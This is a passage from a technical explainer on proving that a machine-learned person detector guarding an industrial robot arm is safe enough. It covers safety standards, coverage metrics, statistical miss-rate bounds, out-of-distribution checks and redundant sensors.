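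This assumes that the errors follow the bell curve far beyond the range the team has measured. That may be reasonable for electronic noise in a laser scanner, but there is little reason to expect it of a learned component. If a reflective jacket makes the network misjudge the distance by two metres, that mistake is unrelated to the spread of its ordinary errors. A detector that outputs only "person" or "no person" has no curve to extrapolate. Applying the 2019 figures to learned components is Morikawa and Matsubara's own proposal, and they say that engineers lack experience with it.

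The 2026 draft combines numbers with methods. One table gives minimum decision probabilities, and another limits how often environmental interference may cause a loss of detection. The first table also includes "coverage probability", which in measurement science means the chance that the true value lies within a stated interval, not coverage of attribute combinations. The draft puts particular emphasis on systematic capability, a grade from 1 to 4 for the confidence that a component is sufficiently free of systematic failures. According to its introduction, the general functional safety standards give too little guidance on ensuring that a sensor detects the specified object under certain environmental conditions. The draft therefore sets requirements for object classes, physical properties, environmental influences, simulation and test plans. A team could take many of its attributes from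 these requirements.

The draft doesn't consider "proven in use", the argument that a product is safe because it has already worked for a long time. Morikawa and Matsubara rate this as one of the two cheapest routes for a learned component, but it requires the software to stay unchanged, so the record of use would have to begin again after each retraining.

The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, put the draft to a vote between February and May 2026. The Serbian standards institute lists it as approved on 15 May for registration as a final draft, and gives 26 February 2027 as the next date in the process.

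### Cars, general AI guidance and the new EU law

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers should make the known hazardous scenarios safe and produce evidence that the unknown hazardous ones are rare enough. The first task requires a systematic search. The second requires something closer to a rate, which will be hard to obtain if Koopman's long-tail argument is right. According to Sahu and Carlan, the standard requires datasets that approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting them.

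ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies specifically to AI in vehicles. It covers the quality and completeness of data, testing methods, and the evidence developers need for a safety argument. ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026), a list of new projects, includes February 2026 proposals for two further parts, one on concepts and one on general requirements.

The main published document on AI in functional safety for machinery and other industries is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), also called TR 5469. It describes risk factors and methods for using AI inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and in the development of safety functions. It is only a technical report, and the functional safety company exida (2025) notes in a set of slides that it contains no requirements. In the same slides, exida says engineers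 need to confirm that the training data "covers" the entire operating domain.

The requirements are supposed to come in a three-part specification, TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of part 1 by the German standards institute DIN, describes requirements for processes, methods and architectures, for use alongside existing functional safety standards. None of the three parts was finished in May 2026, according to *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026), slides by the secretary of the responsible IEC committee. The comment period on a draft of part 3's application examples closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project entry, *Artificial intelligence*.

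The few comments from people involved in TS 22440 suggest that it emphasises method. Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, describes the direction in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* as managing requirements and configurations and giving solid proof that the concept is valid. Belliardi, giving a personal view, says that the probabilistic behaviour of learned systems makes their risk difficult to quantify. This could be a reason to rely on method, but a failure rate is still needed when the standard for the machine sets an hourly limit.

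A new edition of IEC 61508 is also on the way. exida expects it to turn the material in TR 5469 into requirements, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may assess many products themselves, but an outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It is debatable whether this includes a detector whose weights don't change after delivery. The regulation sets no maximum miss rate or minimum coverage, so an outside body assessing the robot arm's detector would have to decide what evidence is enough.

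### Aviation asks for both, without numbers

The clearest official demand for coverage is in EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning, under which the test data should cover the whole operational domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Data are complete if they include the relevant combinations of conditions, and representative if those conditions occur about as often as the domain description specifies. EASA therefore asks for both of the properties that the coverage and failure-rate arguments rely on, but it doesn't set a threshold for either.

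Two 2026 papers by the same team at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) turn these demands into a procedure. The team checks representativeness before completeness, because adding data to correct representativeness would change which combinations the data contain.

For representativeness, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* compares the test data with a target distribution for each attribute. The target should come from real data if possible, then from simulation, a physical assumption or expert judgment. The team rejects the familiar chi-squared test as unsuitable for its very large datasets. It instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for an attribute with values x is

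D = sum over all x of P(x) × log(P(x) ÷ Q(x)),

where P(x) is the target share of a value and Q(x) is its share in the data. A divergence of zero means that the shares match exactly. The team suggests calling anything below 0.05 "excellent" and anything from 0.05 to 0.15 "good", and stresses that these aren't official limits. A value that is absent from the data counts as having a share of one in a million, which keeps the result finite.

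These thresholds are much too forgiving for rare conditions. The table applies them to the share of entries in which a worker kneels.

| Kneeling in the hall | Kneeling in the test data | Divergence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.014 | Excellent |
| 1% | Never | 0.082 | Good |
| 0.1% | Never | 0.006 | Excellent |

In the last row, one worker in a thousand kneels and the test data contain no kneeling at all, yet the data still get an excellent rating. If the detector always missed kneeling workers, the arm would be at 10,000 times the limit for level d. The measure weights each value by how common it is, which suits judging average accuracy but not finding dangerous misses. Checking one attribute at a time also doesn't show whether conditions occur together as often as they should.

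The completeness check would show that kneeling was absent if kneeling was on the list. There is some disagreement about how strict this check has to be. The paper on representativeness says EASA's guidance anticipates pairwise coverage, while its companion paper on completeness requires every combination. In the robot area, pairwise coverage takes 30 tests and covering every combination takes 51,840.

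### What "complete" means in a collision-avoidance system

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* applies the stricter version to VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Five variables describe each encounter. The DLR team divides them into ranges, which it calls bins:

| Variable | Bins | Bins kept |
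|---|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | 100 | 100 |
| Own climb or descent rate | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's climb or descent rate | 32 | 1 |
| Seconds until the aircraft are closest | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 | 1 |
| All combinations | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

The team removes 99.7% of the combinations by fixing two variables. The other aircraft always flies level in the scenarios, and the team leaves out the previous advice because it doesn't describe the positions or movement of the aircraft.

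The advertised reduction of 60% comes after this, from two rules based on the physics of flight. The first removes encounters in which the aircraft can't get dangerously close in the time left. A near-collision means a vertical gap of less than 100 feet, and the pilot's aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet a minute. With t seconds left, the greatest relative height that still matters is therefore

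100 + 53.3 × t feet,

up to the 1,500 feet at the edge of the domain. With ten seconds left, this comes to 633 feet, so testers can ignore an aircraft 1,000 feet above. From about 26 seconds on, every height in the domain matters.

The second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, for example when the pilot's own aircraft is below the other one and descending. This excludes half of the 192,000 combinations. The first rule then removes about a fifth of the rest, leaving 76,416.

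The second rule is harder to justify than the first. It assumes that the aircraft will keep moving apart, but an instruction from the system under test can change that. Suppose the pilot is 500 feet below the other aircraft and descending, and the network wrongly outputs an instruction to climb. At full climb rate, the aircraft could be at the same height within about ten seconds. Testers would want to find that mistake, but the rule removes the combination from the list. A similar rule in the production hall might leave out workers who are walking away from the arm, although the arm could restart while they were still within reach.

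"Complete" means that at least one scenario falls into each of the 76,416 relevant combinations. The team checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which it had not designed for this purpose, and found that they covered only 2,001 combinations, or 2.62%. The most useful result of the procedure is probably the program's list of missing combinations, which engineers can use to generate new scenarios until every combination is covered.

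A combination counts as covered even if the network gives dangerous advice in it. The DLR team states this and calls coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. A single trial without a failure would also be weak evidence, since it is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 95% in that combination.

The method would also be harder to apply to a person detector. Collision avoidance has five numerical variables and known equations of motion, but no equation determines which combinations of worker and overalls can safely be ignored. The procedure also doesn't yet handle attributes that can't be put in numerical order, which in the robot area would include clothing and carried objects.

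### The SIL 1 camera

At least one manufacturer already has a certificate. In April 2025, Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its NeuraSafe camera sensor had been certified for functional safety at SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. The sensor detects people in a critical zone and can stop a machine, prevent it from starting or warn the operator. Invanta says it has installed its sensors around presses, crushers and robotic lines, and calls NeuraSafe the world's first certified camera sensor of its kind.

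SIL 1 corresponds to performance levels b and c, so the certificate wouldn't be enough for a robot arm that requires level d. IEC 61508 limits a SIL 1 function to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour if it has to act more than once a year, and to one failure in ten demands if it acts less often. The hourly limit should apply to a sensor that monitors people around a working machine, but Invanta doesn't say which limit the certificate uses.

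The announcement doesn't give a detection rate either, or the number of trials, the limits of use or the certifier's name. Readers therefore can't tell whether the hourly limit covers the network's failures to recognise people or only faults in the camera and its electronics. If it covers recognition failures, the sensor has to meet the same limit as a detector at level b, which is one dangerous miss in a million entries at ten entries an hour. Otherwise, the certificate could be valid without showing how often the sensor misses someone who is kneeling.

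DGUV Test's rules for certifying cameras on excavators are public, but they require few trials. A company thinking of buying NeuraSafe, however, would need to ask Invanta for the certification report and the safety manual. It should check which clothes, poses, distances and lighting the certifier tested, how many different people took part, and whether the failure calculation includes a probability that the network misses a person.

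## Can coverage and failure statistics be combined into one bound?

A team can combine coverage and failure statistics into one upper bound on the miss rate. It uses the attribute list to sort entries into groups, and random trials to bound how often the detector misses people in each group. But it must also add a term for entries that fit no group, and that term can easily make up nearly all of the total.

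### Thirty groups and a reserve

For the robot arm, the calculation could go like this:

1. Form groups from the attribute list. The six poses and five kinds of clothing make 30 groups.
2. Record ordinary use, sort the entries into groups, and work out each group's share of all entries (w).
3. Draw entries at random from each group and count the dangerous misses.
4. Calculate an upper bound (u) on the miss rate in each group.
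5. Multiply each bound by the group's share and add up the results.
6. Add the share of entries that fit no group (r), as though the detector missed every person in them.

As a formula,

miss rate ≤ w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₃₀u₃₀ + r

The attributes determine only the groups, and everything else about each scene comes from the recordings. If the floor is wet in 5% of the entries in a group, it will be wet in about 5% of that group's trials, even though none of the attributes is about the floor.

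Suppose the team draws 10,000 independent entries from each group and the detector misses nobody. For a single group, the zero-failure formula gives a bound of 3 in 10,000. The total relies on 30 such bounds, however, and at 95% confidence each, one or more could easily be wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the team can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them:

u = ln(30 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 10,000 = 6.4 in 10,000

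If 1% of entries fit no group, the total is 0.99 × 0.064% + 1%, or about 1.06%. The 1% reserve makes up 94% of this. At ten entries an hour, this bound would allow a dangerous miss every nine or ten hours, about 100,000 times the limit for level d.

| Groups | Trials in each | Share outside all groups | Bound from the groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.063% | 1.063% |
| 60 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.070% | 1.070% |
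| 30 | 1 million | 1% | 0.0006% | 1.0006% |
| 30 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.064% | 0.164% |

Adding combinations of listed values barely helps. Splitting the 30 groups into 60 even raises the total slightly, because more bounds have to hold at once. Running a hundred times as many trials in each group reduces the total by only about 6%, while reducing the share outside the groups to 0.1% cuts it by 85%.

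Even for the first row, the team would need to record 10 million entries to find 10,000 examples of a group that makes up one entry in 1,000, which would take 114 years in one hall. Staging entries for rare groups is quicker, but staged entries are not a random sample of actual use.

### A sharper calculation

The sum is too pessimistic about the groups, because it assumes that all 30 could be at their upper limits together. A detector that bad would almost certainly have missed somebody in 300,000 trials. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, correct for this. If group i has miss rate qᵢ and nᵢ trials, the chance of seeing no misses anywhere is at most

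e^−(n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + …)

For a clean result to have at least a 5% chance, the sum in brackets can be no more than 3. In the worst case, all the misses it allows fall in the group with the most exposure per trial, so

miss rate ≤ 3 × the largest value of w ÷ n

This works if that group has at least three trials. With 30 equally common groups, the bound from the groups falls from 0.063% to 0.001%. The total is still 1.001% because a group without trials has no such limit and can contribute its whole share, which is the reserve.

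Some of the odd entries may already be in the recordings. If so, the team can treat them as a 31st group. In 30,000 entries, or about four months of use, roughly 300 would belong to this group. If the detector misses none of them, the total falls to 3 × 0.01 ÷ 300, or one in 10,000. This is probably the easiest improvement available, but 30,000 random entries with no misses would support the same figure without any grouping.

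The groups are still useful if the exposure profile changes. Bishop and Povyakalo wrote for nuclear protection systems, where nobody knows exactly how often each kind of emergency will occur. In their example, 3,000 tests without a failure support a bound of 0.1%, but one of the five classes has only six tests. If that class grows from 0.2% of use to 10.2%, the bound rises to 4%. Running 300 extra tests on it beforehand would limit the bound to 0.22%. A team that expects more kneeling next year could add trials with kneeling workers now.

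The 31st group includes only kinds of oddity that have already occurred. The team still needs a reserve for conditions that the recordings could not contain, such as next year's reflective overalls, and it cannot estimate the size of that reserve from the recordings. The calculations below keep the reserve at 1%.

### Which steps have people carried out?

No published safety case for a person detector seems to include all six steps. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* is one of the most complete. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for a simulated car. Its radar first looks for an object on a collision course, and a learned model then checks the camera image for a pedestrian.

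The SMIRK team tested the model on human figures not used in training and reported misses separately by distance, walking speed, gender and age. Within 50 metres, the model alone missed 165 of about 87,000 pedestrian images, far below the permitted 7%. The car braked in all 25 of the team's combination tests but still hit the pedestrian in two of them, where the pedestrian started within 20 metres of it.

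The safety case does not weight these results by how often each group occurs on real roads, and it gives no confidence bound. Even if the 25 tests had been random trials, they would support a bound on the failure rate no lower than 11%. The image set is much larger, but all its pedestrians come from 1,848 simulated walks by three human figures. There is also no reserve. SMIRK's domain is an empty country road in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian, and nothing appears in the simulator unless a script puts it there. On a real road, the reserve could be very large.

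*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) comes closer to the combined calculation. They sorted 24,650 people in the BDD100K street images by weather and time of day. Their detector found 65% of people overall and 65% in clear daylight, but only five of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Weighting each situation by its frequency gives the same overall 65%, but with about 21 times as much stated uncertainty.

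Their result is an estimate, not an upper bound. For each situation, the method in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data, so the estimated detection rate is 50% when there is no data. The only truck in a foggy night scene went undetected, and the method still estimates a detection rate of 33%. This is a reasonable way to avoid drawing conclusions from one truck, but it is much more generous than a reserve that assumes the detector misses everybody. The method also does not account for conditions missing from its list of situations.

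| Step | *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* | Herd and colleagues | Bishop and Povyakalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form groups | Yes | Yes | Assume they exist |
| Draw random trials from use | No, simulated scenes | Use an existing dataset | Assume independent tests |
| Weight by exposure | No | Yes, as in the dataset | Yes |
| Calculate an upper bound | No | No, an estimate with uncertainty | Yes |
| Add a reserve | No | No | Full share of any untested group |

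Another approach divides the space of possible images into very small cells. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) estimates each cell's share of use and its chance of a wrong classification, even for "empty" cells with no data. An earlier version, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), acknowledges that for ordinary images there are far too many cells to check them all, and suggests checking the most common ones. It also warns that its treatment of empty cells involves a strong assumption if the classifier does worse than random labelling in some regions, as a detector that never recognises a fire-protection suit does.

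### Restricting the hall

The company can reduce the reserve by controlling what happens in the hall, for example by issuing everyone the same overalls, keeping the loading door shut and banning visitors. If these measures reduced the share of entries outside the groups from 1% to 0.1%, the total would fall to 0.16%.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, use a self-moving factory crane as an example of a vehicle whose safety is comparatively easy to assess, because it does a limited job in a protected place and there is less pressure to keep changing its design. The robot arm has the same advantages.

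But people break rules, and emergencies bring in people who never agreed to follow them. One visitor a week in a yellow raincoat would make up 0.06% of entries. To reach level d through rules alone, the company would have to keep exceptions below one in ten million entries, or about one every 114 years. Exceptions might be that rare with a fence and a locked gate, which the detector was supposed to replace.

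### Stopping for unfamiliar images

The team could instead add a program that stops the arm whenever an image looks unlike the training data. If the program caught nine in ten entries outside the groups, the reserve would fall to 0.1%.

SMIRK has such a check, and its test results show that the machine's response to a rejection matters a great deal. The check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It usually rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error is a sign that the image is unfamiliar. The check rejected all the cubes and pyramids that the detector had mistaken for pedestrians. But it also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, because SMIRK does not brake for anything the check rejects.

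Most of the extra misses were of the only man in the final test set, a construction worker. Misses of him rose from 54 to 2,600 across all distances, while misses of the only woman rose from 74 to 87. The training set had no construction workers, so the check correctly flagged him as unfamiliar, and SMIRK therefore did not brake.

The SMIRK team chose this design because braking hard for no reason can also kill somebody. A robot arm can usually stop safely, so an unfamiliar image should make it stop. However, SMIRK's check covers only the area around a pedestrian the detector has already found. If the detector misses a technician in a fire-protection suit, the check has nothing to examine. The team first tried checking whole images, which worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but one odd object made too little difference to the result.

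False alarms also limit how sensitive the check can be, because few factories would keep a robot that stops too often. At 25 images a second, a check that wrongly rejects one image in 10,000 stops the arm nine times an hour. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) describes an earlier laboratory study with no false negatives but 65% false-positive frames. That study's stopping rule ignored the person's distance, so it was bound to stop too often.

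Lanus and Freeman suggest using combination coverage for the same purpose. A monitor would read the attributes of the current scene and raise an alarm if their combination had not occurred in training. They warn that coverage can mislead if the list leaves out an important attribute. In the hall, a monitor with only five clothing labels might label a yellow raincoat as a high-visibility vest and raise no alarm.

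To estimate how often any such check works, the team could leave fire-protection suits out of the training data and count how many the check catches. But the check could perform quite differently on something the team did not anticipate.

### Adding a second channel

A second sensor that can also stop the arm would help even when nobody knows what is wrong with the first. If it misses one person in 1,000 and the two sensors fail independently, both miss the same person in 1.06% × 0.1% of entries, or about one in 100,000. This is 1,000 times lower than with the first sensor alone, but still ten times the limit for level b and 100 times the limit for level d.

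If the failures are not independent, the team needs to know how often the second sensor fails when the detector has missed someone. In the worst case, the detector also misses everyone the second sensor misses, and both fail in one entry in 1,000. Without evidence about the overlap, the team can't claim a lower rate.

That evidence has to come from the unusual 1% of entries, because they account for nearly all of the bound. The team might show that the second sensor misses fewer than one person in 1,000 by observing 3,000 entries in normal operation without a miss. Only about 30 of these would be unusual, and 30 entries without a miss support a bound of only 9.5% on the miss rate for unusual entries.

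Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a robot project that combines a learned detector with conventional motion detection, partly to detect people who are hidden or wearing protective gear. Motion detection complements the learned detector because it doesn't need to recognise a fire-protection suit, but it may fail when someone stands still. Suppose a technician in such a suit walks in and the learned detector misses them, but the motion detector stops the arm. The technician then kneels motionless to read a gauge, so neither channel detects them and the arm restarts. If this happened in one entry in 10,000, the combined miss rate would be at least ten times the figure for independent channels.

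Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection* describes another check, which looks for individual body parts as well as whole people. This should help when a crate hides most of a worker. It would probably help less when a suit covers every body part. If it uses the same cameras, glare could cause both checks to fail.

A laser scanner differs more from a camera, but it also stops for carts, which the camera was chosen to avoid. The robot cell in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) is designed to stop for objects too. Its monitor stops the robot if anything occupies more than 0.1% of the zone around it, and slows it to 70% of normal speed if something is only in the next zone out. A worker counts as an obstacle whatever they wear. However, the monitor uses a neural network to predict which space is occupied, and its developers describe it as a research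 prototype rather than a certified safety system. In the production hall, a certified scanner could guard the space right next to the arm, where carts don't need to go, and the camera could cover the rest.

Assessors rarely know for certain whether two channels are independent. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, therefore use the assessor's probability that the channels do no worse than independent ones. A rough calculation shows how much this doubt matters. If the assessor is 90% sure of it and assumes complete overlap otherwise, the average is

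0.9 × 0.00106% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 0.011%

This is about one in 9,000, so a 10% doubt about independence makes the result ten times worse.

### Learning from use

The company can also start with the fence in place, record what the detector misses and extend the list. The misses are hard to notice because a detector that overlooks a worker reports nothing. Herd and colleagues suggest shadow mode, in which the detector runs without controlling the machine. The demonstration in Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net* uses a camera system alongside conventional protection such as light barriers. With that setup, whenever something crossed a barrier and the detector reported nobody, a person could check whether it was a worker or a cart.

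The records should show whether the detector or the stopping rule was at fault. *Decision-Level Error Attribution* recommends counting how many misses occurred because the detector had no estimate of the person at all and rerunning the stopping rule with the person's true position. If the rule still fails, retraining the detector won't help.

Each new condition on the list can then become a group with its own trials. How quickly this reduces the reserve depends on how many rare conditions the hall has.

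Operating the arm without a miss can also justify gradually extending its use. Bishop and colleagues calculate how long the system is likely to continue without a mishap, rather than the hourly rate. They start from the assessor's confidence that the system has no dangerous faults and make the most pessimistic assumption about everything else. The table applies their results to a year without a dangerous miss.

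| Initial confidence that there are no dangerous faults | Further time with 95% confidence of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 92% | 5 years |
| 50% | 10 weeks |
| 10% | 2 weeks |

The first row applies to a fixed number of machines. If the company keeps adding machines at a steady rate, the five years shrink to about 17 months, because a growing fleet reaches the same total amount of operation sooner.

Being 92% sure that a learned detector has no dangerous faults seems hard to justify when the one that Herd and colleagues tested missed about a third of the people in its images. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that some of the initial confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, since engineers can verify these by conventional methods. For the robot arm, the laser scanner could be one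 such subsystem. The argument would then depend less on the detector, which is probably a good thing.

These calculations also assume that trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines trials that may be correlated. In some of its scenarios, a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a perfect one, possibly because a few failures show that the system has faced difficult conditions and usually handled them.

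After every repair, the team has to decide how much of the old record still counts. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to periods between significant software updates or changes in the environment. Zhao and colleagues' method lets an assessor reuse some evidence after such a change if the assessor can justify a belief about how the old and new failure rates are related. For a detector retrained on fire-protection suits, the team could support such a belief by rerunning the old trials in all 30 groups. A clean result would be some evidence that the new version is no worse in those groups, but little evidence about the entries in the reserve.
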